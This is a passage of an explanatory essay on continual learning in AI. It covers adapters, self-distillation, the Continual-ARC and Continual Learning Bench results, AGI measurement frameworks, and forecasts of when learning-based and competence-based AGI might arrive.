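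Such a collective would not count as AGI on a strict reading of the learning definition. The definition limits the experience a system may use, and 20,000 corrections are a thousand times what the person needed. An employer who needed the common skill would not care, because the collective would learn it sooner than a trainee would. The proposal therefore shows how a poor learner could reach very broad competence quickly. In the same essay, Patel reports a similar idea from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" that absorbs it in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant will seldom see anything important that the others missed.

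### Adapters and dreams that change the weights

For what only one firm needs, a developer can leave the shared weights frozen and train a small addition for that customer. The most popular method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W, and LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B and A are two thin tables and only their numbers change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the addition contains 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter for the bookkeeping firm could therefore hold the rule about invoice dates without affecting customers who do the opposite.

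Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with adapters. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The start-up Engram wants to make adaptation continuous and advertises models that are "always training". One of its founders, Jessy Lin, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models now lack understanding of new and changing contexts more than they lack raw intelligence. The obstacle is again that one user provides little data, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes.

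Self-distillation gets more training material out of the same few lessons. Write c for Monday's correction and x for a new request about an invoice. A model with c in its input answers correctly, and the aim is to find new weights, θ′, that give the same answer without it:

f(θ′, x) ≈ f(θ, c + x)

The computer generates hundreds of requests about invoices in different currencies, records how the model answers them with the correction in its context, and trains the model to give the same answers without the correction. The developer can then delete the correction. Any part of the correction that the requests didn't cover is lost, and the training can damage older skills unless it protects them.

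The updated model can copy only what the old model could already do with the text in its context window. In Byrnes's textbook example, a model that could not make sense of linear algebra from the books has no good answers to copy. To get further, it must attempt exercises and train on the attempts that succeed. In June 2026, researchers at Google proposed combining copying and practice in a method called sleep. One phase moves what the model has recently taken in from its input into the weights of a larger network, which has room for the new knowledge. The other phase, dreaming, trains the model on practice data it has generated. This also changes the weights, unlike the dreaming that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

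Such methods are still fragile. According to Turing Post, *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, a paper from the same month, reports that repeated rounds of learning could make a model collapse instead of building on each other. Rehearsal also depends on the exercises resembling the job, and a model that misunderstands its employer will create misleading exercises.

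A more radical experiment let a model edit its own weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a programming workspace without training tools. In its best session, the model raised its accuracy on problems it had not seen from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of the eight sessions reported for that version of the experiment, it withdrew its edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes do part of the work that engineers normally do in training, but not that it can keep improving over months, as an employee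 does.

Google has also published a design called Titans, which puts a small memory network beside the main one. According to Transformer, the small network changes its weights in response to surprising input while the model is running, and the main network stays frozen. Like the hippocampus, the small network learns quickly and separately from the slower store of knowledge. But by late 2026, the products AI companies sold for remembering individual users and firms mostly used longer context windows and better notes, with adapters for business customers who set up the training themselves.

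### Judging by behaviour

One could ask only whether the system improves as a person would, regardless of the mechanism. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, takes this approach, defining continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, without mentioning weights. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

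The same standard applies under the learning definition, and this seems right. We still call a doctor competent if she looks up doses. Similarly, if a bookkeeping agent improved as fast as a human colleague and kept its other skills, it would be strange to say it hadn't learned just because its lessons were stored in a file.

The mechanism still matters because any actual test has to end. Suppose one agent has a window of 10 million tokens and another updates its weights. On our estimate, six months of the job's language just fits into the window, so the two might get the same score in a six-month trial. In the seventh month the first agent has to start discarding text, and its progress may stop while the other's continues. We could predict this from the size of the window but not from the scores. Similarly, an agent that relies on notes may pass a trial in which every lesson fits into a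 sentence, then fail at the work of the biologist who learned to recognise a macrophage by looking.

A good behavioural test would therefore have to run long enough to produce more information than the agent's memory can hold, and include skills that nobody can write down. It would also have to count the work of anyone the firm hires to maintain the agent's notes and retrain its adapter. Neither Anthropic's customer reports nor OpenAI's memory tests come close to meeting these requirements. They show that products now remember much of what people tell them, which was the bookkeeper's advantage on Tuesday morning, but they don't show that the products can learn a new trade.

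## Measuring learning separately from what a model already knows

Suppose the bookkeeping firm wants to know whether its model is learning the job. In January the model codes 90 per cent of invoices correctly, which may show only that its training covered bookkeeping well. In June it codes 95 per cent correctly. The model may have learned, but June's invoices may also have been easier, or the instructions that staff added over the months may have drawn out knowledge it already had.

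To separate learning from prior knowledge, testers can run two copies of the system on the same invoices in the same order. One copy keeps whatever it has saved, and the testers wipe the other's memory before each invoice. Both start with the same knowledge and get the same hard cases, so if the copy that keeps its memory does better, it is because of what it saved.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) calls the wiped copy the "reset". It tested models on a series of puzzles whose types recurred, giving them no memory of earlier puzzles, so they could not learn from one to the next. They still used 3 to 16 percentage points more of their allowance for hints and mistakes when a type of puzzle came back than when it first appeared, presumably because the later puzzles happened to be harder. A system with memory that used the same share both times would have been learning, but its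 scores alone would not have shown it.

### Twenty-five rules, eight times each

Lenton and colleagues built their test from ARC, a collection of grid puzzles that Chollet designed to go with his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. This ARC is unrelated to the science quiz ARC-Easy. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, such as drawing diagonal lines from each coloured cell. The solver has to work out the rule from a few examples, using only basic notions such as objects and counting, so pretraining helps less than it would in coding or office work.

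The main stream has 25 rules and 200 puzzles. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid, so a system can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. Up to four rules are active at once. A rule typically appears about three times in a burst, then is absent for about thirty puzzles. New rules are introduced throughout the first half of the stream.

For each puzzle, the system receives a grid and a label that identifies the rule. It can submit an answer, which the software marks only as correct or incorrect, or ask for a demonstration, which is another grid with its solution. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses 1 point. The limit is eight of each, so a puzzle uses at most 16 points, and an unsolved puzzle always counts as the full 16. A system that needs three demonstrations and makes one mistake before it solves a puzzle has used 4 points, or 25 per cent of the maximum.

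Let U be the average share of the budget that a system uses over the stream when it keeps its experience, and U₀ the average for its reset. Let U* be the average with perfect memory, which would cost as much as the reset the first time each rule appears and nothing after that. The most that any memory could save is Λ = U₀ − U*, and the share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / Λ

Suppose the reset spends 8 points on every puzzle. With perfect memory, the system would spend 8 points on a rule's first appearance and nothing on the next seven, an average of 1, so Λ is 7 points. If the real system spends 8 points the first time and 4 on each return, its average is 4.5, and L is (8 − 4.5)/7, or 0.5. L is the same whether calculated in points or percentages. A system that keeps nothing useful scores about 0, and one whose notes mislead it scores below 0.

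After the stream, the experimenters freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One has new grids for the 25 familiar rules. The other has rules that never appeared in the stream. The saving on either test is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U and U₀ are now averages over that test. If the reset spends 8 points a puzzle on both tests, and the learner spends 2 on familiar rules and 8 on unfamiliar ones, its savings are 0.75 and 0. It has remembered 25 rules and is no better at working out a 26th.

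Because S is a proportion of what the reset uses, it can be high even when the saving is a small part of the budget. A system that goes from using 2 per cent of the budget to 1 per cent has an S of 0.5, while one that goes from 100 to 90 per cent saves ten times as much but has an S of only 0.1.

### Remembering rules and getting better at new ones

Most runs used two open models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. The models worked through an agent harness, software that gives a model tools and a place to save notes. For comparison, Lenton and colleagues also tested two simple kinds of memory. One replayed every demonstration the system had already paid for, at no further charge. The other had the model write a short program for each rule, stored the program if it reproduced the demonstrations, and ran it when the rule came up again.

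| What the system keeps | Qwen, seen rules | Qwen, unseen rules | GLM, seen rules | GLM, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| One program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Its own notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |

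Stored demonstrations and programs helped a great deal on familiar rules but not measurably on unfamiliar ones. This is to be expected, since a program that draws diagonal lines does not help with counting shapes. But all the ARC rules share basic operations, such as filling cells and moving objects, and a system that had stored those might have done better on new rules too. None of the systems with frozen weights stored them in a form that helped.

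The notes that agents wrote for themselves did worse than stored demonstrations. GLM's notes saved 0.25 over three runs, more than the table's figure from one comparison, but Qwen's saved nothing. Part of the reason was how the harness selected notes. GLM had written a rule in words for every type of puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time, selected without information about which puzzle was coming. The model received the right note on only 40 of 154 returns. The researchers also ran two other harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. One stored general advice that made no difference to the cost, and the other never moved anything into its long-term memory.

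With expert guidance to write, check, store and reuse a program for each rule, GLM's saving on familiar rules rose to 0.74, and GPT-6 Luna's was between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses. So the software could store the lessons well enough, but the agents lacked the judgment to decide what was worth storing, which a human expert supplied. A new employee might get a similar tip, but she would not usually need to be told that a procedure she has just worked out will be useful next time.

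Training the weights was the only method that improved performance on unfamiliar rules. Qwen played, and GLM then stated what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached. The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen on GLM's replies. The share learned on the stream, L, was 0.43, the same as for Qwen with one stored program per rule. L alone therefore doesn't show whether a system has memorised the rules or become better at solving puzzles, but the unseen test does. On that test, the trained model used 60.4 per cent of the budget and its reset used 84.7 per cent, which gives the saving of 0.29. The trained model solved about 49 of the 100 puzzles instead of 19.

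Part of this improvement came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the unseen puzzles with it and 31 without it. Without the harness, untrained Qwen used about 74 per cent of the budget, and measured against that, the trained model's saving shrinks to a little under 0.2. Giving untrained Qwen the written playing rules that its teacher had read saved 0.09. Training clearly did more than that, since the worst trained run solved 47 puzzles and the best untrained run with the rules solved 33. But the case shows a limit of the reset method. The method removes whatever a model could already do at the start, but it does not distinguish between experience teaching a new skill and bringing out one that the model already had.

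The teacher is a bigger obstacle to treating this result as human-like learning. GLM supplied 21,047 replies over 200 puzzles, about 105 per puzzle. Few trainees have a supervisor who shows them a hundred times per task what they should have done. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen only on its own wins and losses, it stalled after a few early successes. In a version of self-distillation, it treated the teacher's moves as moves it had already made and played worse than before.

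More varied experience helped somewhat. When one system served two users with 25 rules each, the saving on unseen rules rose to 0.40. With four users it was 0.39, but retraining from the start on all four users' games raised it to 0.46. The shared system is a small working example of the collective learner that one of Patel's readers described. The trained model also did not measurably forget rules it had not practised for a long time, probably because each round of training replayed all the earlier games.

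These results come from a preprint by staff at Unify, a company that builds agent systems, and the harnesses that did badly were other people's. The researchers have released their code and the records of every run, so others can check the results. Most of the experiments used two modest models on the easiest set of ARC puzzles, and the statistical intervals do not account for how much the results would vary if the same system learned from the stream again. On harder puzzles, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model, showed the same pattern for memory. Stored programs saved 0.92 on familiar rules and nothing on new ones. Nobody has trained a model's weights on the harder puzzles. *CLaaS* (Fallah, 2026) also reports that weight updates transferred better to later work than in-context learning and caused less forgetting, but on only one task.

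### Databases, forecasts and poker

Grid puzzles are deliberately unlike real work, but *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to six more realistic activities: querying a database, working in a codebase, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, predicting sales and playing poker. Each has a hidden structure that a model could not know from pretraining but could discover by doing the task.

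In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews whose tables have obscure names. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it does not use. A person who discovered on question 3 that electronics are priced in cents would not have to look it up again on question 10. Halfway through, a simulated migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

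The radio task depends on memory in another way. The agent receives 90 scans and has to map which channels are in use. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so an agent that looks only at the latest scan will keep reporting occupied channels as free.

For each task, Asawa and colleagues calculated a normalised gain:

gain = (r − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r is the system's average reward when it keeps its experience, r₀ is its average when it starts each problem without it, and r_max is the highest average the task allows. If a system scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, had an average gain of 25.4 per cent.

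Tools built to manage memory did no better. Claude Code, which summarises its history as it grows, came close with 23.9 per cent and did especially well at predicting sales. A system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 per cent and cost the most, at about $63 a run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory. That seems a little strong, because the margins of error are wide, and with GPT-5.4 a memory tool called Mem0 gained almost exactly as much as plain history. The result also depends on how long the history is. Each task has only tens of problems, so the whole history usually fits in the context window, but the history from six months of a real job might not.

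Even the best system learned almost nothing in three of the six activities: the codebase, poker and the disease studies. It did badly in the disease studies with and without memory, apparently because it relied on misleading correlations, although experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable. Some agents also formed a wrong belief about the database early on and kept it despite repeated feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues measured what an agent carried over when conditions changed separately from what it learned afterwards, and found that GPT-5.4 with plain history carried over almost nothing.

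A system can have a high gain and still perform poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2 per cent, not far behind the same model with its full history, but its rewards were much lower, which suggests that the notepad made it worse to begin with. Lenton and colleagues warn that a system can also appear to learn more if it plays badly whenever its memory is empty, so they also compare each system after a reset with the bare model. In a conference talk, Asawa advised people to look at reward, gain and cost together without combining them into one number (AI Engineer, 2026).

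The order of the tasks also affects whether a test can detect learning. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCL* that many earlier benchmarks put tasks in a row without checking whether one helps with the next. They built streams of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning in which later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. A coding agent might, for instance, write a function to read an unusual file format and need it again four tasks later. Shu and colleagues compared these streams with ordinary ones that did not guarantee reuse.

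Different memory designs looked much alike on the ordinary streams, while the controlled streams separated those that picked up reusable material from those that didn't. On ordinary streams and on tasks held back from the agents, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that agents need memory designs that balance taking in new material with reusing old material reliably. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) used generated ARC-style puzzles with known solutions to test what happens as a model keeps rewriting its notes. According to Lenton and colleagues, the notes helped at first and then got worse. The "dreaming" products, which rewrite notes on a schedule, may have the same problem.

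### One-tenth of intelligence

Broader tests of AGI treat learning as one ability among many. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, and each counts for 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent.

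Both scored 0 on long-term memory storage, the ability to stably acquire and keep new information from recent experience. The whole 30-point rise therefore came from the other abilities. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that AI was more than halfway to AGI, and would miss the lack of measured progress on the ability that Sutskever and Patel consider most important.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight abilities equally but require a score of 100 per cent for AGI. A system that cannot learn can score at most 90, so it does not qualify. This is a stricter competence definition than one that asks only for most tasks. If people start to treat 90 or 95 per cent as near enough, a system could qualify without a full score on learning.

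The memory component also requires less than the learning definition. One item requires the system to remember a correction and apply it later without a reminder, as the bookkeeper did with the exchange-rate rule. Others involve recalling a story, the gist of a film, or the steps of a named procedure. A system could do much of this by keeping good notes, and the scores of zero predate the memory features that companies released in 2026. An item under reasoning tests whether a system can infer an unstated rule from feedback. But a system could pass all of these items and still be unable to become an electrician or a tax adviser, because none of them requires months of practice at an unfamiliar skill.

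Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also has ten faculties, but lists learning separately from memory. It defines learning as acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction, which is close to the sense used here. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a 2007 book, which already described AGI as able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

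The framework would give each system a profile showing where it ranks among people on each faculty, instead of a total score, so a zero for learning would remain visible however good the rest was. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. Legg and his colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and not just the model. Memory software would therefore count, which is right if the learner being measured is the whole product.

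However, this is a plan for tests, not a set of results. Its profiles describe imaginary systems, and it acknowledges large gaps in the available tests of learning.

### Could any test certify a human-like learner?

No existing test could show that a system learns as a person does, mainly because nobody has measured how people learn on the same tasks. Experts checked that the tasks in Continual Learning Bench were realistic and learnable, but the main results include no human scores. For Continual-ARC, Lenton and colleagues keep a private set of rules to verify other people's results, and no person has tried those rules. For their hardest puzzles, which are small games, they do scale the cost of a level by the number of actions people needed on the game's first level. That provides a human standard for playing one level but not for improving over a hundred levels.

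Testers can't erase a person's memory between puzzles, but they could give each puzzle in the reset run to a new person. They could then estimate k, the multiple of human experience that a system needs. If people used an average of 2 points to learn a new rule and the system used 5, its k would be about 2.5. The current scoring could not measure a large gap, because it counts at most 16 points per puzzle, or eight times what people needed in this example. If a system failed, testers could not tell whether it needed ten times as much experience as a person or ten thousand times as much.

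Such a comparison would have to use the points themselves, because L and S both subtract what the reset can do. The reset starts each puzzle with no memory of earlier ones, but it still learns from the demonstrations in that puzzle, which is part of what people mean by learning quickly. After three examples of each rule, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5 per cent of the private puzzles it was given. The same model had written the rules, so the figure may overstate its ability. But a system this good at new rules has almost nothing left to save on the unseen test, so it could score an S of 0 there even if it learns puzzles extremely well.

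A certificate would also have to cover skills that take people months to learn. Newer benchmarks are moving towards longer work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents levels of office tasks with realistic documents and software, and they have to pass each level to unlock the next. It checks the results against 16,125 criteria. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines whether agents get better at research as they run a series of machine-learning experiments. But neither tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar trade.

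For now, these tests are better at exposing false claims of learning. On the small games, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8 per cent of the levels by itself and 65.8 per cent in a harness that let it save notes. It also solved 65.8 per cent when its notes were wiped before every level, so carrying notes from one level to the next did not raise its score. Without that check, a company could easily have advertised the improvement as learning from experience.

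## When AGI arrives under each definition

Most people who forecast AGI give a single date, which makes it hard to tell how much depends on their definition and how much on their view of AI progress. In June 2025 Patel gave two dates by which he would take an even bet on different achievements. The first was 2028, for an AI that could do his small firm's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the return. The second was 2032, for an AI that could learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his taste, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

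Patel based the earlier date on the history of language models. He thought AI was about as good at using ordinary computer programs as GPT-2 had been at language, and OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, were more optimistic and had told him to expect reliable computer use by the end of 2026. For on-the-job learning, he had no such trend to extend and saw no obvious way to add the ability to existing models. But GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so another seven years seemed long enough to find a way.

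Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted under Kokotajlo's name, he more or less agreed with Patel about the taxes. He expected an AI that programs better than any person to arrive in early 2028, and considered that about as difficult as the taxes. But he put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did, because he thought AI would by then be speeding up the search for it.

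The two milestones are therefore four years apart for Patel and less than one year apart for Kokotajlo. Neither figure is quite the gap between the two definitions of AGI, because doing one firm's taxes falls far short of doing most paid work. AI would pass a harder test of competence later, which would probably narrow the gap.

### Who expects what

Most other forecasters have dated only one kind of milestone. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he expected a system that can learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. In a December 2 essay, Patel wrote that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

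Douglas was much more optimistic. According to Transformer, he predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By November 2026 nobody had publicly shown this, if "solved" means that a system learns a job as a person does. Products remembered far more about their users than a year earlier, but on Continual-ARC only a system taught at length by a stronger model got clearly better at unfamiliar rules. However, "satisfying" is a loose standard, and a customer who is content with a system that keeps good notes might think it has already been met. Anthropic also has unreleased models, so outsiders can't be sure how far it has got.

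The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, forecasts milestones in AI companies' own work. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of arriving, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

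Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one requires a single system that can pass for human in a text conversation, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn a difficult Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a longer and stricter conversation test, broad exam knowledge, programming skill and the ability to assemble a model car. Both are mainly lists of abilities a system must have, although the Atari game also tests how quickly it learns. In July 2026 the combined forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

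The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, in April and May 2026. It set a much higher standard for AGI, an AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. An expert who answered 2050 and 80 per cent would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent.

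| Forecaster | Stated | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | | | |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Learns white-collar work as a person does | Even odds by end of 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | The same | Even odds by 2032 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | About 2031 to 2036 |
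| Douglas | By early 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| **Competence** | | | |
| Patel | June 2025 | A small firm's taxes, start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90 per cent of professionals in each mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
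| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| **Both** | | | |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like employees | About 2035 |

Karpathy's estimate of a decade belongs under both definitions. He was predicting how long it would take to fix everything that stops an agent from working like an employee, including its lack of lasting memory. The competence he was forecasting therefore includes learning.

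The learning forecasts are older than most of the competence forecasts, so they may be more out of date after a year of rapid change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Patel was among those who moved their forecasts to earlier dates, so 2032 may no longer be his estimate.

### If competence comes first

Kokotajlo expects developers to train models to program and do research. He expects those models to speed up AI research, including research on learning, until somebody finds a way for models to learn as people do. *AI 2027* imagines a gradual transition, in which a company fine-tunes its models weekly, then daily, on more and more experience from real jobs. Within months, a more elegant method replaces this clumsy one.

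In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt expected the same order, although his median date for drastic change was about 2032. He thought developers would get around poor sample efficiency by building many practice environments, using far more data than a person needs, and training each skill once for all copies of a model. They would then probably automate AI research completely before any system learned on the job as efficiently as the best people.

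Patel objects that a researcher without a child's ability to learn will not discover how to build it. But inventors don't need to have the abilities they build into machines. The programmers who built the best chess programs could never have beaten them. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and a system can do both faster than a person without learning from the work as a person would.

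A better version of the objection is that people learn research by doing it. An experienced researcher remembers which of last year's ideas failed and why, and gradually gets better at choosing what to try. A system that can't do this will still need people to choose the direction. One of Patel's readers replied that, even then, people could do their usual research much faster if a future Claude did all the programming, analysed results fairly well and suggested follow-up experiments. The 5 to 15 years of remaining work might then take only 1 to 3.

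How much faster research goes depends on how much of it still needs people. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. If AI does half the work, the pace doubles. The reader's figures imply a fivefold speed-up, so AI would have to do 80 per cent of the work.

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. They found that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of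 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration and that faster growth in computing did not cause it.

People still controlled the work. According to Reuters, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considers those estimates unreliable. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast, which could be consistent with the estimates if much of the work still went at a human pace.

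The finding supports the reader's reply to Patel, since systems that do not learn like people can evidently speed up AI research. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where RLVR works best, and nobody knows whether the search for a better way to learn has sped up as much. Outsiders also can't check all the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important part, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which one would need to judge whether the speed-up will continue.

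### Ten years of research at three speeds

Suppose that at the start of 2028, the search for a human-like learner still needs ten years of research at today's pace. If research goes s times as fast from then on, the search ends in the year

2028 + 10/s

At today's pace it takes ten years and ends at the start of 2038. At three times the pace it takes three years and four months, and at five times the pace it takes two years. Tripling the pace saves almost seven years, and raising it from three to five times saves only 16 months more.

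However, some research can't be speeded up this way. To find out whether a system keeps improving over six months in a job, someone has to give it the job for six months. Suppose researchers need four such trials, and each depends on the result of the one before. Two of the ten years then take two years at any pace, and the search ends in

2028 + 2 + 8/s

| Pace of research from 2028 | If all of it speeds up | If two years of trials do not |
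|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | Start of 2038 | Start of 2038 |
| Three times as fast | May 2031 | September 2032 |
| Five times as fast | Start of 2030 | August 2031 |

With these trials, even infinitely fast research could not finish before 2030. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which AI compresses many years of progress into months. That might happen in work such as programming, where a computer can test the result immediately, but it is harder to imagine for a skill that takes months to observe.

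The same arithmetic shows how far apart Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were in 2025. If Patel's date of 2032 assumed an ordinary pace of research, about five years of work would have remained at the start of 2028. For Kokotajlo to be right, research would have to go five times as fast on average to finish that work in one year. That is the same factor as in the reader's reply, and more than twice what METR measured at Anthropic. But Kokotajlo expected the speed-up to grow once AI could do all the programming, and again once it could do all the research.

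Without the speed-up, the learner could arrive much later than 2032. In June 2025 Patel noted that developers had been increasing the computing used to train the leading models more than fourfold a year, and argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would end this by about 2030. Progress would then depend on new ideas, and he expected the easiest ones to be used up. He therefore thought that AGI would become less likely with each year after 2030, and that the world might still look fairly normal in the 2040s.

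### If the learner comes first

Sutskever doubts that the present approach will automate the discovery of a better one. He told Patel that it "will go some distance and then peter out", although companies might earn enormous revenue from it. He thinks researchers still need to understand better how to generalise from experience, and his own company is working on this. If it or another company succeeds, the first AGI would resemble the eager 15-year-old he describes. It would meet the learning definition on its first day but the competence definition only after some time at work.

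This order is so powerful because copies could merge what they learn. A company could send one copy to learn law, another to learn programming and thousands more to learn other jobs, then combine the lessons in a single model. Human organisations cannot do this, because each new lawyer has to learn the law from the beginning. Patel argued that the combined model might in effect become superintelligent without further improvement in its learning method.

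Sutskever agreed that the economy could grow very rapidly, but found it hard to say how rapidly, since different parts of the world move at different speeds and some countries may regulate the new workers heavily. He also expected companies to specialise. A company that had used a lot of computing and experience to become superb at litigation would be hard to catch, and its rivals would prefer to become superb at something else. Patel objected that the company with the first good learner could have copies of it learn every job in the economy, and Sutskever accepted that the argument was valid.

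By December Patel had become more doubtful about a runaway lead. He expected a crude version of continual learning to appear first, and competitors to copy and improve it. He also suspected that the benefit of extra copies would follow a power law, with each doubling bringing the same proportional improvement. If each doubling removed 10 per cent of the remaining errors, the first thousand copies would remove about 65 per cent of the original errors. Going from a thousand to a million would remove only another 23 per cent of the original errors.

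Merging is itself a difficult form of continual learning. Lessons from thousands of jobs would arrive together, and some would contradict each other. For example, two firms might convert invoices at different exchange rates. A method that learns well from one job might still fail to combine lessons from many.

Greenblatt gave a reason to expect a competent system very soon after one that learns well. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. So if a method learned as efficiently as the best people and needed no more computing than a brain, companies could use it to produce a vastly superhuman system almost at once. If it needed far more computing for each lesson, the change would be slower. But this calculation covers only computing, and the learner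 would also need something to learn from.

### Practice takes time

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that the experience AI would need for broad competence mostly doesn't exist yet. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that systems confined to a data centre will then become good at everything else, because nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and most practice requires the real world.

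Programming is a misleading example because the internet contains programs themselves, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such material to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. A better learner would get more out of each example, but this wouldn't help even a perfect learner when there are no examples.

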